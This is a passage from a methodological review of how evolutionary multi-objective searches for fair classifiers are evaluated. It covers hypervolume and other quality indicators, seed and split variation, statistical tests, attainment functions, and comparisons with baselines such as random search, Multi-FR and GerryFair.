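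FaMOEL beat the search with six fixed fairness measures on hypervolume, but its results on these other indicators were mixed. The fixed search had better generational distance on seven datasets and was never significantly worse. Its solutions were also more evenly spaced on five datasets and less evenly spaced on one. FaMOEL had better spread on five datasets and worse spread on one. Zhang, Liu and Yao conclude that the fixed search had converged to one part of the front. A user whose preferred compromise lies in that part might be better off with the fixed search.

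On the Dutch data, FaMOEL had a lower hypervolume (4.37) than another version of the search (4.82), which optimised the eight objectives that FaMOEL had selected most often. But the other version's models were further from the best known front, less diverse and no more evenly spaced. They lay closer to the centre of the objective space, and Zhang, Liu and Yao suggest that hypervolume favours such models.

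Hypervolume can also change when coverage of the pooled front does not, and vice versa. When Zhang and colleagues left individual unfairness out of their three-objective search on the Default data, hypervolume dropped from 0.414 to 0.095, but coverage was statistically similar (0.57 and 0.54). On the German credit data, leaving out group unfairness made no significant difference to hypervolume, but coverage fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a loss of variety that hypervolume alone would have missed.

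Zitzler and Thiele's coverage measure has a similar name but compares two sets directly. Y covers a third of X, namely A, and X covers none of Y. Coverage needs no scale or reference point, so it is a good check on any hypervolume result. It becomes uninformative with many objectives, because hardly any model dominates another and coverage is close to zero in both directions.

With more than two objectives, it also helps to compute hypervolume for one pair at a time, as La Cava and Moore do. A search with accuracy and eight fairness measures has 36 pairs, eight of which include accuracy. Each pair is easy to plot and shows which fairness measure improved. But the best models for one pair may do very badly on the other measures, so high scores on every pair don't guarantee a good all-round model. Checking for one requires the full hypervolume or a direct look at the models.

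### Combining several indicators

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, combine five indicators in a radar chart, which has one axis for each. They are:

- hypervolume
- the number of non-dominated models, divided by the highest number in any system compared
- the share of a system's models that are non-dominated
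- how evenly the models are distributed
- how much of the best known range they span, averaged over the objectives

The overall score is the area inside the chart, divided by the largest possible area. With the indicators r₁ to r₅ in the order of the axes, this is

(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

Özbulak and colleagues tested the framework on systems trained with gradient-based methods. For a dataset of eye scans from glaucoma patients and healthy people, they compared two systems of 25 models each. Both systems optimised equalised odds, a fairness measure that compares true and false positive rates between groups. System 1 optimised it for gender and system 2 for race. The framework scored both systems on accuracy and on the fairness gaps for gender and race.

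| Indicator | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Number of non-dominated models | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Share of non-dominated models | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Evenness | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Range | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Overall area | 0.28 | 0.35 |

System 1 has the higher hypervolume, but Özbulak and colleagues prefer system 2 overall. Most of system 2's advantage comes from having more non-dominated models, which is useful only if the extra models offer compromises that someone wants.

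In a more extreme case from their simulations, a system with a single non-dominated model and a hypervolume of 0.24 gets an overall score of 0.12. An adjustable system with eight non-dominated models scores 0.43, although its hypervolume is only 0.09. Özbulak and colleagues describe hypervolume as the more reliable indicator in such conflicts.

The area also depends on the order of the axes, because the formula multiplies neighbouring indicators. Rearranging the axes would give system 2 an area between 0.32 and 0.41, though it would still beat system 1 in every order. The second indicator depends on which systems are compared, as pooled scaling does, so a third system with twice as many non-dominated models would halve it for systems 1 and 2. Treating all five indicators equally is also a choice of weights, which Özbulak and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The five separate numbers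 are worth reporting, but the area adds little to them and can hide that they disagree.

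## Repeating runs and testing differences

An evolutionary search returns a different front every time it runs, so one run per method isn't enough to tell which method is better. Researchers repeat each search, usually 20 to 50 times, and test whether the methods differ by more than chance would explain. The conclusions they can draw from the test depend on what changed between the repeats.

### Four sources of variation

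| Source | What varies | How to measure it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Search seed | The initial population, crossover and mutation | Repeat the search on one split with the same model seed |
| Model seed | Starting weights, the order of the training data, the sample each tree in a forest sees | Retrain one candidate with several seeds |
| Data split | Who is in the training, validation and test sets | Repeat with new splits and the same seeds |
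| Dataset | Which people the dataset contains at all | Collect new data, or estimate the effect statistically |

Most fairness studies vary several sources together. d'Alosio and Moussa optimise one fairness measure and repeat each experiment on 20 splits. Saini and colleagues optimise one fairness measure per run and also use 20 splits, changing the seeds each time. The spread of their scores combines the first three sources, so it shows how much the result would change if someone repeated the whole study on the same data, but not which source is responsible. It leaves out the fourth source because every split draws on the same people.

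Zhang and colleagues' design is harder to interpret because they report 30 independent trials with five-fold cross-validation but don't explain how the trials relate to the folds. Their three-objective search optimises two fairness measures. If they ran six trials on each fold, the 30 runs share only five test sets.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, show how to separate variation between seeds from uncertainty due to test-set sampling. They trained a speech recognition system with six seeds, without a fairness objective, and computed the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among accent groups. Expanding the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings reduced the sampling uncertainty ninefold, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. Running more seeds can't substitute for enlarging the test set, or vice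 versa.

Repeats also can't reveal a poor choice of test population. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) examined eight mitigation methods on census income data and reports that the average approval gap was 138% larger on random test sets, which keep the natural mix of people, than on balanced ones. More repeats on the balanced sets would only have given a more precise estimate of the smaller gap.

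### How much fairness depends on the seed

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same network 50 times on one split of a US income dataset, with no fairness objective. The average odds gap varied far more between runs than the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Most of the variation disappeared when only the starting weights changed, but it stayed as large as before when only the order of the training data changed. They trace the variation in fairness to under-represented groups, whose predictions are less certain, and find that the last few training updates strongly influence a model's fairness.

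Their network had one hidden layer of 64 nodes, like those of Zhang and colleagues. In that search, each child's fairness score probably depends partly on which people came last in its burst of training. The search keeps the trained network, so a child that scored well by chance stays unchanged. Searches that evolve settings or sample weights have a bigger problem, because retraining with the same settings or weights but another seed can give a model with a different fairness gap.

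The random seed can affect fairness results more than the factor a study is testing. Ginjala and colleagues studied how audio compression affects fairness. With their smaller training set, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression explained 8%, whereas compression explained around 90% of the variation in the gender and age gaps. Error rates on speech similar to the training data differed by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds, so an accuracy check would not have flagged the seeds that produced unfair models. The seed mattered much less with more varied training data.

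Fixing the seed doesn't always make a run repeatable, because parallel hardware can add up numbers in a different order each time. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, 2022) gives an example of a disparity score that was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in an identical rerun. These scores fall on either side of the 20% threshold used in one US legal case.

Other models hardly vary between runs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a mitigation pipeline based on logistic regression with 20 seeds. The pipeline altered 86 predictions for age in 19 runs and 87 in the other. Training a logistic regression normally leads to the same solution from any starting point, so repeating it with new model seeds mostly wastes computation. Seed variation can matter more when the test set is small. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that it was small compared with the differences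 between methods on every dataset except one, which had 400 test rows.

### How much hypervolume varies

The next table shows the test hypervolume of the three-objective search by Zhang and colleagues over 30 trials.

| Dataset | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 52% |
| German | 0.0470 | 0.0079 | 17% |
| COMPAS | 0.1360 | 0.0117 | 9% |
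| Default | 0.4141 | 0.0239 | 6% |
| LSAT | 0.0157 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Adult | 0.3172 | 0.0054 | 2% |
| Bank | 0.4451 | 0.0052 | 1% |
| Dutch | 0.1195 | 0.0013 | 1% |

Student and LSAT have the same mean, but the standard deviation on Student is 19 times larger. A single run predicts the next run's score well on Dutch but very poorly on Student.

On Student, the version of the search without individual unfairness had a mean hypervolume of 0.0103 and a standard deviation of 0.0107. Hypervolume can't be negative, so a standard deviation above the mean implies a lopsided distribution, with many scores near zero and a few high ones. The median and quartiles describe such results better than the mean.

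d'Alosio and Moussa report a hypervolume of 0.269 ± 0.026 for FairRF on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute. Their version with support vector machines scores 0.266 ± 0.024. The difference of 0.003 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. FairRF has the highest mean, or ties for it, in five of eight scenarios, but in three of those five its lead is 0.003 or less. Counting the highest means therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

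### Choosing a test

The right test depends on whether the methods use the same splits. The invented example below gives the hypervolumes of two methods on six shared splits.

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Method Q | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

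The Wilcoxon rank-sum test is for independent runs. It pools all 12 scores, ranks them and checks whether one method has more of the high ranks than chance would explain. Here it gives p = 0.39, because the splits differ from each other much more than the methods do.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is for runs that share a split. It ranks the six differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. Here all six are positive. If neither method is better, the probability that all six have the same sign is 2/2⁶ = 0.03. The test is more sensitive here than an unpaired test because it removes the variation between splits. But if the runs share nothing, the pairing is arbitrary and the result depends on the order in which the runs are listed.

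d'Alosio and Moussa give every method the same splits and use the signed-rank test, which fits their design. Zhang and colleagues use the rank-sum test, which is correct if their 30 trials really are independent. Saini and colleagues name the signed-rank test in their text but the rank-sum test in the caption of their results, so anyone reusing the analysis should check the code.

With three or more methods on the same splits, the usual start is the Friedman test. It ranks the methods within each split and adds up the ranks. For n splits, k methods and rank sums R₁ to R_k, the statistic is

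Q = 12 / (nk(k + 1)) × Σ Rⱼ² − 3n(k + 1)

If one of three methods comes first on all 20 splits and the other two each come second on 10, the rank sums are 20, 50 and 50, and Q is 30. A value above 6 is significant at the 5% level. The Friedman test shows only that some methods differ. To find out which, Saini and colleagues follow it with pairwise signed-rank tests and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With three pairs, the threshold is 0.05 / 3 = 0.017.

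They run this procedure for 11 datasets and four pairs of objectives, which makes 44 Friedman tests. Even if the methods were identical, about two of the 44 would be significant by chance. They find far more than that, but any single significant result is weak evidence on its own.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, since a trivial one becomes significant with enough runs. The Vargha–Delaney effect size is the probability that a random run of P scores higher than a random run of Q:

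Â = P(P > Q) + ½ P(P = Q)

An Â of 0.5 means no difference. d'Alosio and Moussa treat values between 0.44 and 0.56 as negligible and values from 0.71 as large. In the example, P scores higher in 24 of the 36 possible pairs, so Â is 0.67, a medium effect on their scale. P wins on all six shared splits, but Â ignores the pairing and so understates how consistent P is. For paired runs, the share of splits won and the median difference, here 0.035, are worth reporting too. For FairRF and the support-vector version on COMPAS by race, Â would be about 0.53 if the scores were normally distributed.

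### Several datasets in one model

Testing each dataset separately doesn't give an overall answer, and pooling all the runs treats 20 results on one dataset as if they came from 20 datasets. Saini and colleagues solve this with a mixed-effects model:

hypervolume ~ method × predictive measure × fairness measure + (1 | dataset/replicate)

The terms before the plus sign estimate the average effects of the method and the two measures, alone and in combination. The last term gives a separate baseline to each dataset and to each replicate within a dataset. If one split is easy for every method, all of its scores rise together, and the model attributes the rise to the baseline rather than to any method. The model covers 2,640 hypervolumes, from three methods, four pairs of measures, 11 datasets and 20 replicates.

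Evolution outperformed equal weights by about 0.13 on subgroup false negative fairness, with a 95% credible interval from 0.021 to 0.226. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in this interval. Weights from the fixed formula did not differ clearly from equal weights.

Saini and colleagues also removed one term at a time from the model to see how much worse it predicted. Removing the interaction between method and fairness measure made predictions clearly worse, which supports their conclusion that the benefit of evolution depends on the fairness objective. The fairness measure itself had by far the largest effect, but this means little because hypervolumes calculated on different objectives are not comparable.

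Their model lets the baseline vary between datasets but holds each method's benefit constant. If evolved weights help a lot on some datasets and not at all on others, the interval will be too narrow for predicting the benefit on a new dataset. Replacing the last term with (method | dataset) + (1 | dataset:replicate) would let the benefit vary, though 11 datasets are few for estimating how much it varies.

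### Why more seeds can't replace more splits

Running more seeds on a few splits is tempting, because the data preparation is already done. Let σ²_split be the variance of the difference between two methods across splits, and σ²_seed its variance across seeds within a split. With S splits and R seeds on each, the average difference has a variance of

σ²_split / S + σ²_seed / (S × R)

Extra seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.02. Five splits with six seeds each give a standard error of 0.0097. Treating these 30 runs as independent in a test would give 0.0052 instead and greatly overstate the evidence. Using thirty splits with one seed each takes the same number of searches and does reduce the standard error to 0.0052.

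Even 30 splits are not 30 independent experiments, because they reuse the same people. In two random 70/30 splits of 1,000 people, the training sets share about 490 of their 700 members. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, give the variance of an average of K correlated results as

ψ(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

where ψ is the variance of one result and ρ the correlation between any two. For K-fold cross-validation, a common approximation sets ρ to 1/K, which is the share of the data in each test fold. If the same rule holds for random splits with 30% test data, 20 of them are worth only 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 3.0 independent datasets, and no number of splits is worth more than 3.3. This is a rough estimate, but the limit itself is real. A significant result over 20 splits of the German credit data is good evidence about those 1,000 people and much weaker evidence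 about the next 1,000.

### When the conclusion depends on the partition

Barrainkua and colleagues measured how often the choice of partition changes a study's conclusion. They ran 10,000 different ten-fold cross-validations on the German credit data and compared fair training methods on accuracy and equal opportunity for age. None of the methods used evolution. Differences of up to 0.01 counted as ties. One comparison came out like this:

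| Conclusion | Share of partitions |
|---|---|
| A is more accurate, B is fairer | 80% |
| B is better on at least one measure and no worse on the other | 15% |
| A is better on at least one measure and no worse on the other | 4% |
| No practical difference | 1% |

A researcher who ran cross-validation once would have had a one in five chance of reaching a different conclusion from the usual one.

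Their remedy is to report probabilities instead of a verdict. For each group, the method adds one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix and draws a set of plausible underlying probabilities. It then draws a new confusion matrix of the same size from these probabilities and calculates all the measures. Repeating this thousands of times gives a joint distribution of accuracy and fairness. For cross-validation, the method first shrinks the counts to allow for the correlation between folds.

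In the loan example, the equal opportunity difference is −0.10. Based on the drawn probabilities, there is a 95% probability that the true value is between about −0.16 and −0.03. In the redrawn matrices, the difference ranges from −0.19 to almost 0, as it might with another 1,000 applicants.

On a typical partition, the method assigned a probability of 82% to the correct conclusion in the table, close to the true 80%. On one of the most misleading partitions, where ordinary cross-validation favoured A, it assigned 22% to A being better and 64% to the correct conclusion. The method compares single models, so with Pareto fronts it is suited to comparing the models that a fixed selection rule picks from them. Barrainkua and colleagues consider more than three objectives impractical, because one method then almost never beats another on all of them.

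### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting d at the 5% level with independent runs, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

This formula also reproduces the seed counts that Ginjala and colleagues recommend for speech recognition. The table applies it to the standard deviations above.

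| Case | σ | Difference to detect | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, three objectives | 0.00125 | 0.0012 (1% of the mean) | 18 |
| Student, three objectives | 0.0082 | 0.0016 (10% of the mean) | 425 |
| COMPAS by race, FairRF | 0.025 | 0.010 | 99 |
| COMPAS by race, FairRF | 0.025 | 0.003 | about 1,100 |

Twenty runs are more than enough for some datasets but far too few for others. Settling a difference of 0.003 would take 1,100 searches, which is impractical, and a difference that small hardly matters to a user.

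Using the same splits for both methods can avoid most of these runs. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across splits, the number of runs needed falls from 99 to 20. Rank-based tests need about 5% more runs than the formula gives if the scores are roughly normal. A two-sided signed-rank test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six splits, and a two-sided rank-sum test can't reach it with fewer than four runs per method.

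A pilot study can give only a rough estimate of σ. After ten pilot runs, the true value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and the required number of runs varies by a factor of about seven across that range. Ginjala and colleagues, who had six runs, describe their seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Showing that a method is better in general requires more datasets, not more runs on each one. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) therefore calculates the required number of problems separately from the required number of runs per problem. If a method wins on all five datasets in a study, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06, regardless of the number of runs on each.

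### How often runs reach each compromise

Equal hypervolumes can also hide differences between runs of the same search. Suppose a search on the loan data runs three times and returns these fronts, with error first and approval gap second:

- Run 1: (0.15, 0.20), (0.18, 0.10), (0.25, 0.04)
- Run 2: (0.14, 0.15), (0.20, 0.08)
- Run 3: (0.16, 0.12), (0.22, 0.05)

With a reference point of (0.30, 0.30), all three hypervolumes are about 0.03.

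Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, proposed looking at how often runs reach each possible goal. A run attains a goal z if it has a model at least as good as z on every objective. The empirical attainment function is the share of runs that do:

α(z) = (runs that attain z) / (all runs)

Runs 1 and 2 achieve an error of at most 0.20 and a gap of at most 0.10, but run 3 does not, so α is 2/3. If the limits on error and gap are 0.20 and 0.15, α is 1. If they are 0.16 and 0.12, it is 1/3.

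With two objectives, the easiest way to summarise the function is to sort the runs' smallest gaps at each error limit.

| Largest error allowed | Gap in the best run | Gap in the median run | Gap in the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.15 | none | none |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
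| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The median column shows the 50% attainment surface, the best results that at least half the runs reach. With more runs, the 25% and 75% surfaces work like quartiles. A bank that can accept an error of 0.20 can see that a typical run achieves a gap of 0.10 and a bad run 0.12.

The average hypervolume equals the integral of the attainment function over the region bounded by the reference point. It can therefore rise by the same amount whether the search becomes more reliable at the accurate end of the front or at the fair end. The attainment surfaces show which end improved.

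No single run produced the median surface as its front. Two of the three runs attain (0.15, 0.20), and two attain (0.25, 0.05), but only run 1 attains both. Fonseca and Fleming call this the main limitation of their approach, because α treats every goal separately. A second-order attainment function partly fixes this by giving the share of runs that attain two goals together.

Fonseca and Fleming ran two genetic algorithms 21 times each on an engineering problem and tested for differences along the combined median surface. One algorithm did better at the ends of the front and worse in the middle, though the difference in the middle was no longer significant at the 99% confidence level. They warn that testing many neighbouring points raises the risk of false positives. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes an alternative Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type test that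 compares two methods' attainment functions as a whole. It uses the largest difference between them, so it doesn't need a separate test for each point.

Even identical fronts can contain different models. Two loan classifiers with an error of 0.15 could classify up to 30% of applicants differently if their errors fall on different people. An applicant might then get a loan or not depending on the random seed. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) considers such arbitrary predictions so widespread that it questions the practical value of accuracy and fairness scores. That goes a bit far for group measures, which average over many people. But a bank should know how often two runs of its own search lead to different decisions. It can select a model from each front with the same rule and count the applicants they classify differently.

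### Problems that more runs don't fix

A comparison can be repeatable and still depend on its settings. *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2022) discusses how results change with the stopping rule, the population size and the choice of indicator. If one search converges quickly and another slowly, stopping after 20 generations favours the first, and stopping after 200 may favour the second. More runs make each result more certain, but comparing the methods at two or three stopping points is what shows whether the ranking holds.

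*On Statistical Analysis of MOEAs with Multiple Performance Indicators* points out that testing several indicators separately can miss real differences. For example, two searches could have similar ranges of hypervolume and of generational distance, while one of them always has the smaller distance at any given hypervolume. Only a joint test would detect this difference. Eftimov, Korošec and Koroušić Seljak (2017) instead rank the methods on each indicator, using the whole distribution of scores rather than the mean or median, and then combine the rankings.

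A search algorithm can also be biased towards certain solutions for reasons unrelated to the data. In *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation*, Kudela, van Stein and colleagues (2026) tested 120 algorithms on 11 artificial two-objective problems, none involving fairness. The objective values were random and unrelated to the candidate solutions, so an unbiased algorithm should have searched the whole permitted range equally. Many algorithms were instead biased towards the edges of the range, the centre or both. Kudela and colleagues suspect that the bias towards the edges comes from a common repair rule, which moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit.

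Saini and colleagues use that repair rule to keep their sample weights between 0 and 2. If many weights on a front are exactly 0 or 2, the cause may be the rule rather than the data. Repeating the runs can't reveal this bias, because every run has it. A direct check is to replace the objective scores with random numbers, run the search many times and see where the weights end up.

The bias was easier to see when more candidates were non-dominated, which suggests it could matter more in searches with many fairness measures. But Kudela and colleagues tested only the algorithms' default settings in one software package, and did not establish whether the bias makes results worse on real problems.

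### Reporting checklist

A paper that compares searches should include:

1. The number of runs, splits and seeds per split, and which seeds changed between runs.
2. Whether all methods used the same splits.
3. The hypervolume of every run in a data file, with the median and quartiles in the text.
4. The smallest difference that would matter to a user, fixed before the main experiment, and the number of runs needed to detect it.
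5. The name of each test, whether it was one-sided, the total number of tests and the correction for them.
6. An effect size for every comparison and, for shared splits, the share of splits each method won.
7. The number of separate datasets, counting two protected attributes in the same data as one dataset.
8. The median attainment surface of each method with the 25% and 75% surfaces, or a table of the same values at a few error limits.
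9. The gap and error of the model that a fixed rule selects in each run, and how often the models from different runs disagree about the same person.
10. The results at a second computing budget.

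## Checking the results against simpler methods

An evolutionary search that reliably beats another over repeated runs may still not be worth using, because a simpler method might do just as well with less computation. The simplest such method is random search, which tries random candidates and keeps the non-dominated ones. Only two of the evolutionary studies below included random search, and it ranked first in one of them.

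### Giving every method the same chance

A fair comparison needs equal computing budgets, best measured by the number of models trained, since training takes most of the time. Saini and colleagues give each method 1,000 evaluations per run, but their evolutionary search trains about 11,000 forests because of cross-validation, while a competing method trains only one forest per evaluation. La Cava gives every method one hour. A time limit accounts for all computation, but it also favours methods with faster code.

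Random search should use the same encoding, number of candidates, validation data and method of extracting the Pareto front as the evolutionary search. It is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because for any one compromise between the objectives, 60 random candidates have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one from the best 5%. Evolutionary search is worth using only if good candidates are much rarer than one in 20 and combining them tends to produce better ones.

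The other baselines need as much tuning as the evolutionary search gets. If a baseline has a parameter that trades accuracy against fairness, researchers should run the baseline at many values of that parameter so that it also produces a Pareto front.

Another useful comparison is a method that takes one accurate classifier and sets a separate approval threshold for each group. With 100 possible thresholds for each of two groups, one trained model gives 10,000 classifiers, and a bank can score them all in seconds. The method uses each applicant's group at the time of the decision, so it cannot be used where the rules forbid using that information.

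### Comparing a set with a single model

Many competing methods return only one model, which can be compared with a front in several ways. Suppose the evolutionary search returns three loan models, each given as (error, approval gap): A (0.15, 0.20), B (0.18, 0.10) and C (0.25, 0.04). A competing method returns one model, R, at (0.19, 0.11).

| Rule | Result | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether any model in the set dominates R | B does | Favours large sets |
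| Compare R with the average of the set | R dominates the average, (0.193, 0.113) | Usually favours the single model |
| Count places on the joint front | Three for the set, none for R | Favours large sets |

Under the dominance rule, a large set has many chances to include a model that dominates R. If each of 100 models had an independent 2% chance of dominating R, at least one would do so 87% of the time. Also reporting the share of the set that R dominates makes the comparison more balanced, and here R dominates none of the three models.

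Averaging usually understates a front, because the average of very different compromises is often worse than the models in the middle. But it overstates a front that bulges away from the ideal corner. For example, without B, the front consists of A, C and D (0.22, 0.12), and their average of (0.207, 0.12) dominates D, even though a model with those scores may not exist.

A method can raise its count of places on the joint front by producing near-copies of one model. If R were at (0.17, 0.12), it would be on the joint front and the count would be three to one. Ten extra models that differ from B only in the third decimal could make it 13 to one without giving the bank any new choice.

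When the preferred trade-off between objectives is known, it is better to use validation scores to pick one model from each method in the same way, and compare those models. The result applies only to that trade-off, so a study should repeat the comparison for a few others.

### FairRF and its 26 rivals

d'Alosio and Moussa test FairRF in 11 scenarios, eight with one protected attribute and three with two. The 26 rivals are four versions of their own search with other classifiers, five ordinary classifiers, random search, and 16 versions of published methods for reducing bias.

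The hypervolume results compare FairRF only with its own variants. FairRF came first or tied in five of eight scenarios and was significantly better in 21 of 32 pairwise comparisons. The logistic regression version had a higher hypervolume on census income by sex (0.245 to 0.230) and on medical expenditure by race (0.064 to 0.058). All five versions use the same evolutionary search, so these results compare classifiers but do not test whether evolution helps.

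The comparison with random search is more relevant. These are averages over the eight scenarios with one protected attribute:

| Method | Accuracy | Approval gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.781 | 0.137 | 0.083 |
| Random search | 0.779 | 0.122 | 0.076 |
| FairRF | 0.789 | 0.104 | 0.063 |

FairRF had a smaller approval gap and higher accuracy than random search in all eight scenarios. But random search achieved 43% of FairRF's reduction in the approval gap without evolution. Evolution may not account for all of the rest, because the description is unclear about whether random search discarded dominated forests before averaging. If it didn't, FairRF had an advantage just from filtering its candidates.

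The ordinary forests also look weaker than they should. D'Alosio and Moussa say they tuned these forests by grid search over the same settings. Yet on the census data the forests reached 84.1% accuracy, while FairRF's fronts averaged about 85.5%. Flipping people's protected attributes is unlikely to make a forest more accurate, so the grid search probably missed some good settings. This casts doubt on the finding that FairRF improves accuracy as well as fairness.

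The reported drop in recall (the true positive rate) may not be real. For each ordinary classifier in the published results, recall equals accuracy in every scenario. This happens when the code averages recall over both outcomes, weighting each by its frequency. FairRF's recall doesn't equal its accuracy, so the code seems to average recall differently for FairRF than for the ordinary classifiers.

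To compare FairRF with published methods, d'Alosio and Moussa count each method's solutions on a joint Pareto front for each pair of one fairness and one predictive measure. Reweighting the training data for a logistic regression did best on the approval gap, the one fairness measure that FairRF optimises. A post-processing method that changes a forest's predictions to equalise odds did best on the average odds gap. No method was clearly best on equal opportunity. FairRF consistently had many solutions on the front when the predictive measure was accuracy or the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It also had more solutions there than FairHOME, a method for intersectional groups, for every pair of measures.

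It is unclear whether these counts use FairRF's averaged scores or all its individual forests. Counting individual forests would give it more chances of a place. Either way, a team that mainly wants a small approval gap should try reweighting first, since it takes only one training run.

### Evolved sample weights

In the experiments by Saini and colleagues, which optimised one fairness measure per run, evolved weights had a significantly higher hypervolume than both equal weights and the fixed formula's weights on this many of the 11 datasets:

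| Predictive objective | Approval gap | Subgroup false negatives (SFN) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 2 |
| AUROC | 7 | 5 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier's scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

The competing methods had little chance of producing a good front, because each method's forests differed only in their random seed and had roughly the same trade-off. The results show, unsurprisingly, that varying the weights works better than varying the seed, but not that evolution is a good way to vary the weights. Testing that would require a comparison with 1,000 random sets of weights.

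An even simpler rival would blend the equal weights with the formula's weights:

weight = 1 + t × (formula weight − 1)

With t = 0 all weights are equal, and with t = 1 they match the formula. In the firefighter example, the promoted Hispanic firefighter's weight would rise from 1 to 1.8. Twenty values of t would give a small Pareto front after only 20 training runs.

The size of evolution's advantage is also hard to judge. For accuracy and the approval gap, Saini and colleagues estimate an advantage of 0.65 over equal weights, with a 95% credible interval from 0.53 to 0.77. The estimates are probably in log-odds, the scale on which this kind of statistical model works, because 0.65 can't be a plain difference in hypervolume. The maximum hypervolume is 1, so equal weights would have to average at most 0.35, but a single forest with 75% accuracy and a gap of 0.20 already scores 0.60.

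In that case, the estimated advantage of 0.13 for SFN would be only about 0.02 in hypervolume for scores near 0.8. Saini and colleagues choose their fronts on test data, so an advantage of that size could be due to luck. For AUROC with SFN, the estimate is 0.05 and its interval includes zero.

### Two fairness measures against Multi-FR

The three-objective search by Zhang and colleagues matched or exceeded the hypervolume of its own versions with fewer objectives on all eight datasets. It was harder to beat Multi-FR, which uses gradients to train a single network on all three objectives and adjusts the weight of each objective during training.

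Multi-FR's results depend heavily on how it rescales the gradients. When it didn't rescale them, every evolutionary run on every dataset found a network that dominated Multi-FR's. The table gives the ranges for three versions of Multi-FR with rescaling.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs where an evolved network dominates Multi-FR's | Evolved networks that Multi-FR's network dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 61–73% | 28–39% |
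| German | 65–84% | 8–17% |
| COMPAS | 79–92% | under 1% |
| LSAT | 11–100% | 0–8% |
| Default | 45–100% | 0–2% |
| Adult | 2–37% | 3–5% |
| Bank | 66–83% | about 1% |
| Dutch | 7–24% | about 1% |

Against the best version of Multi-FR for each dataset, evolution dominates in more than half of the pairs on only four: Student, German, COMPAS and Bank. On Adult, neither method usually wins, and 93% of the evolved networks neither dominate the best version's network nor are worse than it on every count.

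Evolution offers more choice because it produces 100 networks and Multi-FR produces one, but Multi-FR might also offer plenty if it were run 100 times. It would be fairer to train Multi-FR with different seeds and fixed preferences, then compare the two fronts.

### Genetic programming and FOMO against GerryFair

La Cava and Moore compared genetic programming with GerryFair, a game-theoretic method in which one player trains a classifier and the other looks for the subgroup it treats worst. The parameter γ sets how much unfairness GerryFair allows, so running it with many values of γ produces a front.

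GerryFair was run with 100 values of γ, but all six versions of genetic programming beat it. The random initial population ranked best. This random search was significantly better than every other method except ordinary lexicase selection, although it trained only 100 models and the full searches trained about 10,000 each. NSGA-II with one fairness objective was no better than simple tournament selection.

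The advantage over GerryFair seems to come from the programs that build new features, since even random ones were enough. La Cava and Moore suspect overfitting, which can affect both error and fairness. Their datasets had between 395 and 2,020 people, and few of the 100 final models remained non-dominated on the test data. NSGA-II was also handicapped because it minimised the average gap over simple groups such as all women, while the models were tested on the worst subgroup an auditor could find.

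GerryFair trains up to 20,000 models to produce a whole front, twice as many as genetic programming. It trains two models per iteration and has to repeat its 100 iterations for each of the 100 values of γ. The estimate that genetic programming needs 50 times as much model training is misleading because it ignores this repetition and compares 100 models per generation with GerryFair's two per iteration. The repetition may also explain why the measured running times differed by a factor of only two to five.

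FOMO, La Cava's method for evolving sample weights, allows a more direct comparison with GerryFair because both methods used the same two classifiers. FOMO optimised one fairness measure at a time, based on either false positives or false negatives. It had the higher median hypervolume on all four datasets with logistic regression, and on all but Student, the smallest dataset, with gradient boosting. Overall, its advantage was significant for both classifiers.

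La Cava acknowledges that the datasets were small and that other methods might do better than GerryFair. A bigger omission is random search, which had performed best on the same four datasets three years earlier.

### Giving accuracy priority

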